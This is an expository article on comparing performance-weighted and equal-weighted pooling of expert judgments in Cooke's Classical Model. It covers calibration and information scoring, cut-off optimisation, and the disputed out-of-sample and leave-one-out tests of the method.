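# Performance weighting and equal weighting of expert judgments: what out-of-sample tests show

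## What is being compared, and why test it on unseen questions?

Expert elicitation means asking experts for numerical estimates, together with their uncertainty, when data and models cannot supply them. An analyst usually asks several experts, who usually disagree, and must combine their answers because a regulator or health ministry needs one probability distribution to act on. Equal weighting gives each of n experts a weight of 1/n. Performance weighting gives more weight to experts who did better on test questions whose answers the analyst can check. Its best-known form is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Researchers have argued for years about which method gives better answers, and much of the argument is about how to test them fairly, because the answers to the questions a panel's client cares about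 rarely become known in time.

### A panel of three

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many people a newly identified foodborne pathogen will infect next year. It asks three experts, and each gives three numbers, or quantiles. The expert sees a 5% chance that the true number is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second (the median) and a 95% chance that it is below the third. In the expert's view, then, there is a 90% chance that the true number lies between the first and the third. According to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018), this is the usual format in the Classical Model. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of infections.

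| | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Expert B | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Expert C | 50 | 80 | 110 |
| Equal-weighted pool (one third each) | 11 | 41 | 105 |
| Weighted pool (A 0.2, B 0.8, C 0) | 12 | 36 | 79 |

Both pools are linear pools, or weighted averages of the experts' probability distributions. If F₁(x), F₂(x) and F₃(x) are the probabilities the experts give to the truth being below x, the pool's probability is w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + w₃F₃(x), with weights that add up to one. Three quantiles don't determine a whole distribution, so the analyst has to fill in the rest. Here the analyst spreads each expert's probability evenly between the stated numbers, over a total range from 0 to 120.

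Now say the country's hospitals can cope with 80,000 cases. Expert A puts the chance of exceeding that at 2.5%, B at 5% and C at 50%. The equal-weighted pool averages these to 19%, while the weighted pool, which ignores C, gives 4.5%. A minister who reads only the medians, 41,000 and 36,000, would do much the same thing under either scheme. A minister who reads the upper tail would probably build extra capacity under equal weighting and leave things alone under the other. If C happens to be the one who understands this pathogen, leaving things alone is a bad mistake. (Papers on the Classical Model call the pool itself "the decision maker", which takes some getting used to.)

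Averaging the experts' numbers is different from averaging their distributions. In this panel it would give 27, 47 and 77, a much narrower range than either pool, because it hides the disagreement between A and C. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give a more extreme example, in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the true value to be. A linear pool still gives probability to both experts' ranges.

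### Seed questions and target questions

In the Classical Model, the weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0 come from seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose true answers the experts do not know, but the analyst knows or will soon know. The target questions are the ones the panel was convened to answer. The experts give quantiles for both kinds. The analyst scores the seed answers, mainly on whether the truth falls inside the experts' ranges as often as they said it would, and secondarily on how narrow the ranges are. The analyst then uses the resulting weights to combine the experts' answers to the target questions.

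For one seed question in an elicitation on foodborne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested in 2016 were positive for Salmonella. The answer was 200. Cooke and colleagues report that the experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of the equal-weighted and performance-weighted pools were both close to 200.

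Seed questions need to come from the experts' own field. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, do not work, because experts answer them no better than anyone else. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early experiment that compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers scored significantly better on technical items, but the two groups did not differ significantly on general knowledge.

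Colson and Cooke illustrate the method with a study of the North American Great Lakes. Nine experts assessed 13 seed questions and 41 target questions about the damage that invasive species arriving by ship had done to fishing, wildlife watching and water supply. The seed questions were about quantities for 2006, such as pounds of fish landed, that US agencies had not yet published. The target questions were about the same quantities in 2025, and also what they would have been if the St Lawrence Seaway had never opened to ocean shipping. Performance weighting gave all the weight to two of the nine experts, about 0.65 to one and 0.35 to the other. Much as in the invented panel, the medians of the performance-weighted and equal-weighted pools were similar, but the equal-weighted pool's 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

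### Where the idea comes from

Combining estimates is older than weighting them. In 1906, visitors to an English livestock show guessed what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and Francis Galton borrowed the 787 legible entry cards. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) took the median as the group's estimate, on the principle of "one vote one value", and reported 1,207 lb against a true weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and corrected the median to 1,208 lb and the true weight to 1,197 lb, which was also the mean of the entries. Later accounts often credit Galton with using the mean, but he gave it only in reply to a reader's letter. Wallis notes that a one-off competition offers no way to calculate weights other than equal ones.

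The accuracy of 787 people's collective guess about one ox is a poor guide to how small panels perform on harder questions. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to have very fat tails, meaning that enormous misses are not especially rare. His simulations show that averages of fat-tailed quantities may never settle on a stable value, however many quantities are included.

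The statistician Mervyn Stone formalized the linear pool in 1961 as the "opinion pool", with equal weights as one special case. Bates and Granger then introduced the idea of basing weights on past performance. In their 1969 paper, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001), they combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using weights based on each set's past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean-square error than either set alone. They also warned against using only the better forecast, since the discarded one "nearly always contains some useful independent information". That warning is hard to reconcile with a method that gave zero weight to seven of nine Great Lakes experts. Colson and Cooke reply that adding other experts to the best one often just dilutes the best one's assessments.

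Bates and Granger had a series of past forecasts to learn from. Most expert panels don't. Nobody has a record of predicting the collapse of ice sheets, for example. The Classical Model, which Cooke proposed with Max Mendel and Wil Thijs in 1988 and set out in full in a 1991 book, uses seed questions to create a short track record during the elicitation.

The method spread through engineering first. Cooke (2021), in *Building on Foundations*, recalls that it began with applications at ESTEC, the European Space Agency's technical centre, and that nuclear safety work in the 1990s produced the procedures guide that later panels followed. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, reviewed the applications of the first 17 years, whose subjects included reactors, chemical plants, dikes, aviation and space debris. Since then, panels have estimated sea-level rise from melting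 ice sheets, the spread of Asian carp in Lake Erie and, for the World Health Organization, the global burden of foodborne disease. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, officials relied on the method throughout an eruption that lasted from 1995 to 2018.

### Two cases

The case for performance weighting starts from the fact that many experts perform badly. Cooke and colleagues looked at 530 experts on 49 panels run since 2006. For about three-quarters of them, a standard statistical test would reject the expert's probabilities at the 5% level, because the true answers fell outside the stated ranges too often or were otherwise too unevenly placed. These were credentialed specialists answering questions from their own fields. Yet most panels have at least one or two members who pass. Equal weighting mixes their judgments with everyone else's, and the usual pooled distribution then has to be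 very wide to be right. There is also no obvious shortcut to finding the good performers. In a review of six panels that Colson and Cooke cite, experts' ratings of one another tracked years of experience and publication records but not actual performance. If experts differ this much and a dozen questions can reveal it, ignoring that information seems unreasonable.

Defenders of equal weighting reply that a dozen seed questions may not reveal which experts are better. A weight is itself an estimate, so setting it adds uncertainty that equal weights avoid, a point that *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) takes from the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe. Critics also object that different seed questions could have produced different weights. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) adds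 that one common cause may drive several seed answers. If that cause turns out differently from what the field expected, those answers all shift together, so ten seed questions may provide less evidence than ten independent ones. Good seed questions also take a lot of work to find, and equal weighting doesn't need them. In forecasting more broadly, *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) describes the improvement of elaborate weights over equal weights as marginal.

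Both sides accept that experts differ and that ten answers are a noisy sample. They disagree mostly about whether the real differences between experts are large enough to detect despite the noise, and whether those differences carry over from the seed questions to the target questions.

### Why the seeds cannot mark their own homework

Scoring both pools on the seed questions is an in-sample test, because the same questions were used to set the performance weights. Such a test favours performance weighting even when the experts are all equally good.

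Suppose nine experts answer ten questions independently, and their 90% ranges are exactly right, so that each range has a 10% chance of missing the truth. Each expert has a 0.07 probability of three or more misses, so the chance that at least one of them does this badly is 1 − 0.93⁹, or about 48%. If an analyst cuts that expert's weight, the pool will look better on those ten questions because some bad answers count for less. It will be no better on the next ten, because the expert was only unlucky. The standard version of the Classical Model also chooses its cut-off, the score below which an expert gets zero weight, so that the pool does as well as possible on the seed questions. Equal weights are set without using the seed questions, so they get no such advantage.

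Early evidence for performance weighting came from scoring it on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Cooke and Goossens compared weighting schemes this way on 45 panels, and *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* objects that such scores may not show how well the weights generalise to other quantities. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 panels in-sample, but in 26 when they scored the pooled judgments on seed questions held back from the weighting. The in-sample test therefore overstated the advantage of performance weighting, though it still won in a clear majority of panels on the held-back questions.

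An out-of-sample test uses questions that played no part in setting the weights. Ideally these would be the target questions themselves, and researchers would compare the pools once the true answers were known, but this is rarely possible. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later obtained the target answers for only two of the 45 early panels and for none of the 33 that followed. Some targets can never have an observable answer, such as how many fish a Great Lakes region would have if the seaway had not opened.

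Researchers therefore settle for cross-validation. They split the seed questions into a training set, used to fix the weights, and a test set, used to compare the resulting pool with the equal-weighted one, and they repeat this over many splits. There are 45 ways to choose the pair left out when eight of ten seeds are used for training. With so few seeds, it is hard to make both the training set large enough to give stable weights and the test set large enough to distinguish the two pools' performance.

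Cross-validation tests the weighting method rather than the particular pool the client receives, because each split produces its own weights, which may differ a good deal from the final ones. The held-back questions are also seed questions, so if experts' scores differ because of something peculiar to seed questions, the result might not extend to the target questions, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge.

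## How does the Classical Model turn seed answers into weights?

The analyst calculates the weights the client will use from the full set of seed questions, and each split in a cross-validation repeats that calculation on a subset. The calculation gives each expert two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for information. Most of what people like and dislike about the method comes from how the accuracy score is calculated.

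### Counting where the true values fall

An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible values into four bins. From lowest to highest, their stated probabilities are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) for every expert and every question. After N seed questions, the analyst works out the fraction of true values that landed in each bin, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄), and computes

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

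The sum in brackets is the relative entropy of the observed frequencies with respect to the stated ones. It is zero when they match exactly and grows as they diverge, and an empty bin adds nothing to it. If the true values fall into the bins independently and with the stated probabilities, then for large N the whole statistic follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (four bins, less one because the fractions must add up to one). The expert's statistical accuracy is a p-value, the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as the observed value. A score near zero means that frequencies this far from the stated probabilities would rarely arise if those probabilities were right.

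Take two new experts, A and B (no relation to the invented panel above), who answer the same ten seed questions. Expert A's true values fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the bins. The statistic is 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.889) = 0.89, and the p-value is about 0.83. Expert B's fall 3, 2, 2, 3, so B's 90% ranges missed the truth six times out of ten. B's statistic is 20 × (0.6 ln 6 + 0.4 ln 0.444) = 15.0, with a p-value of about 0.002. The same formula gives these scores for some other patterns:

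| True values in the four bins | Misses | Statistic | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (Expert A) | 2 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 (Expert B) | 6 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 5, 0, 0, 5 | 10 | 46.1 | less than a billionth |

Expert A has the highest score possible with ten questions. A perfect match would need half a true value in each outer bin, and *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) notes that a score of 1 takes at least 20 questions. An expert whose ranges never miss scores slightly lower than A, because 90% ranges should miss occasionally, but this mild penalty for caution is far smaller than the penalty for overconfidence.

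The calibration score depends only on which bin each true value falls in, so a true value just above the 95% quantile counts the same as one a thousand times larger. Colson and Cooke defend this by arguing that seed questions come in different units, and that there is no sensible way to add an error in bacterial counts to an error in micrograms of nitrogen per litre. But it can produce odd results. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give identical answers to ten questions except for four medians. One expert has the pattern 1, 4, 4, 1 and scores 0.83. The other gets those four medians exactly right, which puts the true values in the bin below the median, produces the pattern 1, 6, 2, 1 and cuts the score to 0.39. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into a gap like this, because both experts are well calibrated. However, the weights are proportional to the scores, so with similar information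 scores, the expert with the four perfect medians would get about half the weight of the other.

The p-values are rough at this sample size. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, mentions a common rule of thumb that each bin should have at least five expected observations. With ten seed questions, each outer bin has 0.5. Hanea and Nane simulated the statistic for ten questions and found its distribution quite far from chi-square. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, concede the point but argue that the approximation can still pick out large differences between experts, which panels usually contain. That seems fair for large differences. Across the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke studied, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's, and no plausible correction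 to the p-values would reverse an ordering like that, though a correction could easily change how two decent experts share the weight.

Dependence between seed questions is harder to dismiss. In simulations of such dependence, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* finds that the standard calibration score can put up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts below the 5% level.

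### Measuring concentration

Accuracy alone would let experts get by with very wide ranges, so the analyst also computes an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles, and the true value if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. A flat distribution over this interval serves as the background. (For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst makes it flat on a logarithmic scale.) If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the interval that the expert's four bins take up, the information score for that question is

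p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

and the expert's overall score is the average over the seed questions. Apart from its possible effect on the interval, the true answer plays no part.

Suppose the question concerns a percentage and the interval runs from 0 to 100. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 give an information score of 0.55. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 give about 1.15, so halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score. The score also depends on how the probability is spread within the range. One of Hanea and Nane's examples, with quantiles of 15, 17 and 75, has a 90% range three times as wide as the one from 40 to 60 but also scores about 1.15, because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

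An expert's information score also depends on the rest of the panel. If one expert gives an upper quantile far above the others', the interval widens and the other experts' scores rise, so information scores from different panels are not comparable.

### From two scores to one weight

An expert's combined score is the product of their statistical accuracy and information scores. Suppose Expert A has an information score of 0.55 and Expert B has twice that, 1.10. With a statistical accuracy score of 0.83, A has a combined score of 0.83 × 0.55, or about 0.46. B's statistical accuracy score is 0.0018, so B's combined score is 0.0018 × 1.10, or about 0.002. When the analyst divides each combined score by their sum, A gets 99.6% of the weight and B gets 0.4%. B would need roughly 460 times A's information score to get equal weight, but Cooke reports that information scores within a panel typically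 differ by a factor of less than three.

The model deliberately gives statistical accuracy more influence than information. Cooke describes accuracy as a "fast" function, one that changes by orders of magnitude within a panel, and information as a "slow" one. When the two are multiplied, accuracy largely determines the weights, and information only adjusts the shares of experts who are about equally accurate. An overconfident expert therefore can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges. The same design makes the weights sensitive to single answers when there are only ten seed questions.

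Before normalising, the analyst applies a cut-off, α:

weight before normalising = statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy is at least α; otherwise 0

The theory behind the method requires a positive cut-off but doesn't specify its value. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits the statistician Simon French with the idea of choosing the cut-off that gives the pool the best combined score. Only the experts' own accuracy scores need to be tried as cut-offs, so a panel of nine yields at most nine different pools, from everyone down to the single most accurate expert. The analyst works out each pool's quantiles on the seed questions, scores the pool as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose pool scores best. According to Cooke, this cut-off is typically so high that only one or two experts have any weight.

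*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports that, on real data, the weights that give the pool the best score generally don't reflect how well the individual experts did. If the analyst searched directly for those weights, an expert's influence would look haphazard, and experts might tilt their answers to steer the result. The Classical Model instead lets the analyst tune only α.

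Because of this restriction, the optimised pool isn't always the best available. Hanea and Nane describe a defence panel in which three experts tied for the highest possible statistical accuracy on 13 seed questions. Since the cut-off depends only on statistical accuracy, all three entered the pool together, and the pool scored worse than they did individually. Removing one particular expert from the panel restored the score.

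Supporters of the method say that an expert with zero weight still contributes, because the expert's quantiles help to set the interval for each question. They add that the weighted experts have usually already supplied what that expert knows. Hanea and Nane report that in a panel on melting ice sheets, where two experts held all the weight, removing a zero-weight expert cut the pool's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. The effect is real but makes a strange defence, because the panel hardly uses an expert's view of the ice sheets if that expert's quantiles only move the ends of an interval.

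The calculation comes in three main versions:

- **Global weights** use each expert's average information score over all the seed questions, so an expert has the same weight everywhere.
- **Item weights** use the information score for the question at hand, multiplied by the same statistical accuracy. An expert who gives a wide range on one target question loses weight on that question and keeps it on others.
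- **Non-optimised weights** set the cut-off to zero, so everyone stays in, with weights proportional to combined scores.

Item weights are attractive if experts know which questions they know less about, but they don't clearly beat global weights in practice. Hanea and Nane re-ran 74 studies, and item weights had the higher combined score in 41% of them. Item and global weights are identical whenever a single expert holds all the weight.

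Some analysts do not optimise the cut-off. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these panels, prefers one low enough to keep every expert in the pool. Cooke calls this "not really consistent with the scoring rule philosophy" but says it has worked well. Others fix the cut-off at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, which shares the weight among all experts with acceptable accuracy.

### Do the weights reward honest answers?

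A strictly proper scoring rule gives experts an incentive to state what they really believe, because only doing so maximises their expected score. The idea goes back to Bruno de Finetti in 1937, and most such rules score one forecast at a time. The Classical Model scores all the seed answers together, and its combined score is only *asymptotically* strictly proper. This means that as the number of seed questions grows without limit, an expert gets the highest expected score by, and only by, giving quantiles whose bin probabilities match the expert's average beliefs across the questions. According to Nane and Cooke, the expert must regard the seed questions as independent, and there must be a cut-off strictly between 0 and 1.

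Without a cut-off, an expert could gain weight by shrinking every range towards a point, which raises the information score without limit. Statistical accuracy would collapse, but for a fixed number of questions it would never quite reach zero, so a high enough information score could outweigh it. The cut-off gives such an expert zero weight.

The proof does not cover non-optimised weights, because they have no cut-off. A larger limitation is that the theorem holds only as the number of seed questions grows without limit. It does not guarantee that honest answers maximise an expert's expected score on a panel with the usual ten or so.

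In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly *for each variable*. A constructed case shows why they might not. Suppose an expert faces 20 seed questions, gives absurdly wide ranges on 18 of them, and deliberately misses the other two, one on each side. If the medians happen to split the 18 evenly, the true values fall in the pattern 1, 9, 9, 1 and the statistical accuracy score is a perfect 1, although none of the 90% ranges expresses a 90% belief. The wide ranges would lower the expert's information score, and few people would sabotage two answers to improve a score. Still, the accuracy score does not distinguish this expert from an honest one, because errors in opposite directions cancel across questions.

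Cooke did not dispute this, but replied that rewarding individual answers and obtaining a good combination are different goals, and that rules which serve the first can fail at the second. In his example, two weather forecasters each give a chance of rain for 1,000 days, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. For one of them, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the other, whom he calls timid, it never rains on days with a forecast below 50% and always rains on the rest. Cooke later warned against basing decisions on the timid forecasts, yet they score higher on the quadratic score, a standard strictly proper rule for single forecasts on which higher is better. The timid forecaster scores 0.835 and the accurate one 0.665.

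The example shows that the goals differ, but the timid forecaster is still a fairly good guide. If a farmer covers a crop whenever the forecast exceeds 50%, rain catches the crop uncovered on 125 days with the accurate forecaster and never with the timid one. At other thresholds, the timid forecaster does better or ties, and the farmer covers the crop equally often with either forecaster. But the timid forecaster's probabilities are wrong. That matters a great deal to the clients the Classical Model is meant for, who have to set a dike height or a hospital budget from the 95% point of a distribution.

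Cooke's other example is stronger. An expert says that each of 100 coin tosses has a 50% chance of heads. If the analyst scores each toss separately and adds up the scores, the expert gets the same total for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails, so the total doesn't show that 100 heads would mean something is badly wrong with the expert's claim. An analyst who compares frequencies over the whole set, as in the Classical Model, would notice the problem at once. Clemen's doubt about incentives still holds, but Cooke has a decent reason for accepting that drawback.

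### How the weights do on their own seed questions

Colson and Cooke compared performance weighting with equal weighting in-sample on 33 panels run between 2006 and March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weighting did better in 32 of them. On average, global weights gave a combined score 3.36 times that of equal weighting, and item weights gave one 3.86 times as high. (These averages are geometric means, which treat a doubling and a halving as cancelling out.) The best expert alone also beat equal weighting, by a factor of 1.84. In a later set of 58 studies, Cooke found that item weights beat equal weighting in 53.

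In the Great Lakes panel, one of the more dramatic cases, the equal-weighted pool had a statistical accuracy of 0.04, which a standard test would reject, and the best expert scored 0.45. The performance-weighted pool scored 0.93. Equal weighting did better in only one of the 33 panels, a group of four experts in Nebraska who assessed how a grant programme affected children's enrolment in health insurance. The best of them had a statistical accuracy of only 0.03 but got all the weight, and the resulting pool had a combined score of 0.05, against 0.26 for equal weighting. Performance weighting can lose even on its own seed questions because the optimisation cannot choose the equal-weighted pool, so its 32 wins are slightly more impressive than they might seem.

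These results still settle little, because the test is in-sample. It also measured performance by the product of accuracy and information, which is what the weights are built from. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* suggests that this measure may automatically have favoured Cooke's method in the earlier comparisons, and the same worry applies here. The scores that Colson and Cooke list show how much the optimised cut-off contributes. With non-optimised weights, the geometric mean ratio to equal weighting is about 1.7 instead of 3.36, and equal weighting wins six of the 33 panels instead of one.

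The combined score also overstates how much performance weighting improves accuracy. Hanea and Nane compared optimised global weights with equal weights in 63 studies with at least ten seed questions, treating small differences in statistical accuracy as ties. Global weights were clearly more accurate in 51% of the studies, clearly less accurate in 8%, and tied in 41%. They scored higher on information in the vast majority. But a pool of one or two experts will usually be more concentrated than a pool of ten, whether or not those experts are any good, because averaging in more distributions tends to spread the result. Narrower ranges are useful only if they still contain the true values on other questions.

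## What did the first out-of-sample tests find, and why did they conflict?

Clemen was also the first to ask how performance weighting does out-of-sample. His 2008 comment used the early panels that Cooke and Goossens had collected, and over the next four years several other researchers ran tests on the same panels. The results conflicted partly because the researchers held out questions in different ways and partly because some of the computer code was faulty, but small samples alone would produce much of the disagreement.

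### The tests and their counts

Clemen used a leave-one-out test. The analyst removes one seed question, recalculates the weights from the others, and uses the resulting pool to predict the answer to the removed question. Repeating this for each of ten seed questions, for example, produces ten predictions from ten slightly different pools. The analyst scores these predictions together, as if a single pool had made them all, and compares the result with the equal-weighted pool's score.

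Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of the 14 panels Clemen examined. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win nine or more panels about 21% of the time. Clemen concluded that the methods did not differ significantly, and likened equal weighting to an index fund that stock-market gurus never beat. Cooke pointed out that Clemen had not said how he chose the 14 panels, but checked half of the results and confirmed them.

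Colson and Cooke recount that Lin and Cheng applied the same design to more panels in two papers. The 2008 paper covered 28 panels and found performance weighting significantly better, though its advantage was smaller than in-sample. The 2009 paper covered 40 and found no significant difference. In 2012 Lin and Huang again left out one seed at a time but used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of each probability forecast separately. They used regression to study how the score varied with the weighting method, the number of experts and seeds, the experts' overconfidence and the dependence between them.

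Cooke answered Clemen with a different test, which used one fixed set of weights to predict the answers to many new questions, as is done for a client. Fourteen panels had the required minimum of 16 seed questions, but the software could no longer read one of them, so 13 remained. Cooke divided each panel's seed questions into a first and a second half and used each half to set the weights for predicting the other, which gave 26 comparisons. Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 20 of them.

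Cooke gives 0.0012 as the probability that performance weighting would win 20 or more of the 26 comparisons if the methods were equally good. But 0.0012 is the probability of 21 or more wins, and the probability of 20 or more is 0.0047. Both calculations treat the comparisons as independent, although each panel supplies two that use the same experts. Performance weighting won both comparisons in nine panels, lost both in two and split the other two. If the methods were equally good, the chance of it winning at least nine of the eleven panels that were not split would be about 0.03, which is still reasonable evidence but much weaker than Cooke's figure.

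Performance weighting had the higher information score in 22 of the 26 comparisons. Its statistical accuracy was higher in 13, lower in 7 and equal in 6. Two of its 20 overall wins came from a panel on soil in which both pools had a statistical accuracy of 0.001 or less, so neither was useful.

Flandoli, Giorgi and colleagues (2011) tested five datasets. They held back 30% of the seeds or eight, whichever was more, and drew 500 random splits of each dataset. They also tested their own model, which rewards experts whose central estimates are close to the true values. According to Colson and Cooke, the Classical Model generally had better statistical accuracy than equal weighting or the new model.

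### Is leaving one out unfair?

Cooke objects that the leave-one-out test is biased against performance weighting. If an expert badly misjudged one seed question, removing it improves the expert's record and raises the expert's weight, and the analyst then tests the pool on that same question. Experts who answered it well lose weight when their answers would have helped. This happens each time a seed question is left out.

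*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) uses a coin as an illustration. Expert 1 says the probability of heads is 0.8, and Expert 2 says 0.2. The analyst weights each expert by the probability the expert gave to the tosses observed so far, a rule that is simpler than the Classical Model's score but behaves similarly. After five heads and five tails, the experts have equal weights, so the pool's probability of heads is 0.5, the same as under equal weighting.

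When the analyst removes one tail, the remaining five heads and four tails are four times as probable under Expert 1's view as under Expert 2's, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The pool's probability of heads is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which leaves 0.32 for the removed tail. By symmetry, a removed head also gets 0.32. Over all ten tosses, the performance-weighted pool gives the results a probability of 0.32¹⁰, against 0.5¹⁰ for the equal-weighted pool. The test therefore makes performance weighting look about a hundred times worse, although the two pools were identical before the analyst removed anything.

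The arithmetic is right, but the dataset is unusual because it has equal numbers of heads and tails. Removing any toss leaves more of the opposite result, so the pool always favors the wrong result. Ten tosses of a fair coin split evenly only about a quarter of the time. The table below covers all possible sequences. Its scores are averages of the natural logarithm of the probability given to each result, so scores closer to zero are better. Equal weighting always scores −0.693.

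| Split of the ten tosses | Share of all sequences | Leave-one-out score of performance weighting | Score of the final performance-weighted pool on new tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 25% | −1.139 | −0.693 |
| 6–4 | 41% | −0.857 | −0.858 |
| 7–3 | 23% | −0.646 | −0.912 |
| 8–2 or more uneven | 11% | −0.471 | −0.916 |
| Average | | −0.835 | −0.836 |

On average, leave-one-out is almost exactly right. Performance weighting does worse than equal weighting here because the coin is fair, so any tilt towards one expert is a mistake. The average loss is a factor of about four over ten tosses, far less than the hundredfold loss on balanced data. For a single dataset, however, leave-one-out is very misleading. It gives its lowest scores when the final pool is at its best and its highest when the pool is furthest wrong.

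The agreement between the two averages follows from a general result. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, show that when the data are independent draws from one source, a method's expected cross-validation score equals its expected loss on new data after training on as many items as each training set contains (n − 1 for leave-one-out). Seed questions aren't independent draws from one source, but that is a problem for any form of cross-validation. The result applies to losses calculated for each item and then averaged, such as the Brier score, so leave-one-out bias is a poor reason to dismiss Lin and Huang's study. Cooke's separate complaint about scoring questions one at a time still applies to the study.

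The result does not carry over to statistical accuracy, which is one p-value for the whole set of questions, not an average of scores for each question. The bin counts are right on average, but the p-value also depends on how the misses vary together. In a leave-one-out test, each prediction comes from weights that shifted because that question was left out. Cooke found that removing one seed from a 23-seed panel on atmospheric dispersion could move one expert's weight from 0.77 to anywhere between 0.41 and 1.

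A test without the guarantee isn't necessarily biased against performance weighting, and can even be biased in its favor. In the coin example, if the analyst multiplies the ten probabilities together instead of averaging their logarithms, and then averages the products over all possible sequences, leave-one-out makes performance weighting look 1.8 times better than equal weighting, though the two would tie exactly on ten new tosses. This happens because a few very uneven sequences, on which leave-one-out overrates performance weighting, dominate the average.

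Research on machine learning gives Cooke's view some support. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, prove that removing an item always moves the average of the remaining data away from it. They also test models on random data, scoring each by the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which should be 0.5 in a fair test. Logistic regression, which tends to predict close to the training average on such data, scored 0.23 under leave-one-out. Two more flexible model types each scored 0.48, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the method being tested.

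Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, had found a similar bias when they pooled predictions from different training sets before scoring them. Scoring each test set separately and averaging the results avoided it. That remedy doesn't help in Clemen's test, because a p-value based on one held-back question gives almost no information about a pool's accuracy.

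So Cooke is probably right that Clemen's test was somewhat too harsh on performance weighting, but the hundredfold loss doesn't show how much too harsh it was. The objection also can't fully explain the conflict, since Lin and Cheng used the same supposedly biased design in 2008 and found a significant advantage for performance weighting.

### Results that do not match

EXCALIBUR, the standard program for the Classical Model, cannot run cross-validations, so Lin and Cheng wrote their own code, as did Flandoli and colleagues. EXCALIBUR can still be used to check such code on individual cases. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, Cooke (2016) compares Lin and Cheng's 2008 in-sample scores with the published ones. The two sets should match, but many of the scores are far apart. For a panel on sulphur trioxide, Lin and Cheng gave performance weighting a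 combined score of 2.53, while the published figure is 0.55. For a panel on space debris, they gave 0.000006 instead of 0.25. In six of the 28 cases, Cooke could not tell which panel they had analysed.

Even the equal-weighted scores differ, although equal weighting doesn't require calculating any weights. A panel on groundwater, for example, has 0.05 in one list and 0.16 in the other. Lin and Cheng may not be responsible for all the differences, because some of the published scores came from an old MS-DOS program that handled very small p-values crudely. In their 2009 paper, Lin and Cheng also say that they dropped questions few experts had answered and experts who had answered few questions. EXCALIBUR keeps such experts and scores everyone as if they had answered fewer questions. If Lin and Cheng had already dropped data in 2008, that would explain some of the mismatches in the number of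 seed questions, but Cooke has no explanation for most of the differences in scores.

These discrepancies cast more doubt on the size of the reported advantage than on the count of wins. Cooke lists both sets of scores for 21 panels, and they agree on the in-sample winner in 19. In the other two, Lin and Cheng's scores favour equal weighting, while the published scores favour performance weighting. Margins are usually narrower out-of-sample, though, so the same errors could easily change more winners there. The change from a significant result in 2008 to a null one in 2009 could be due to the extra panels, the deleted data or the code, so neither analysis deserves much weight until someone reruns both.

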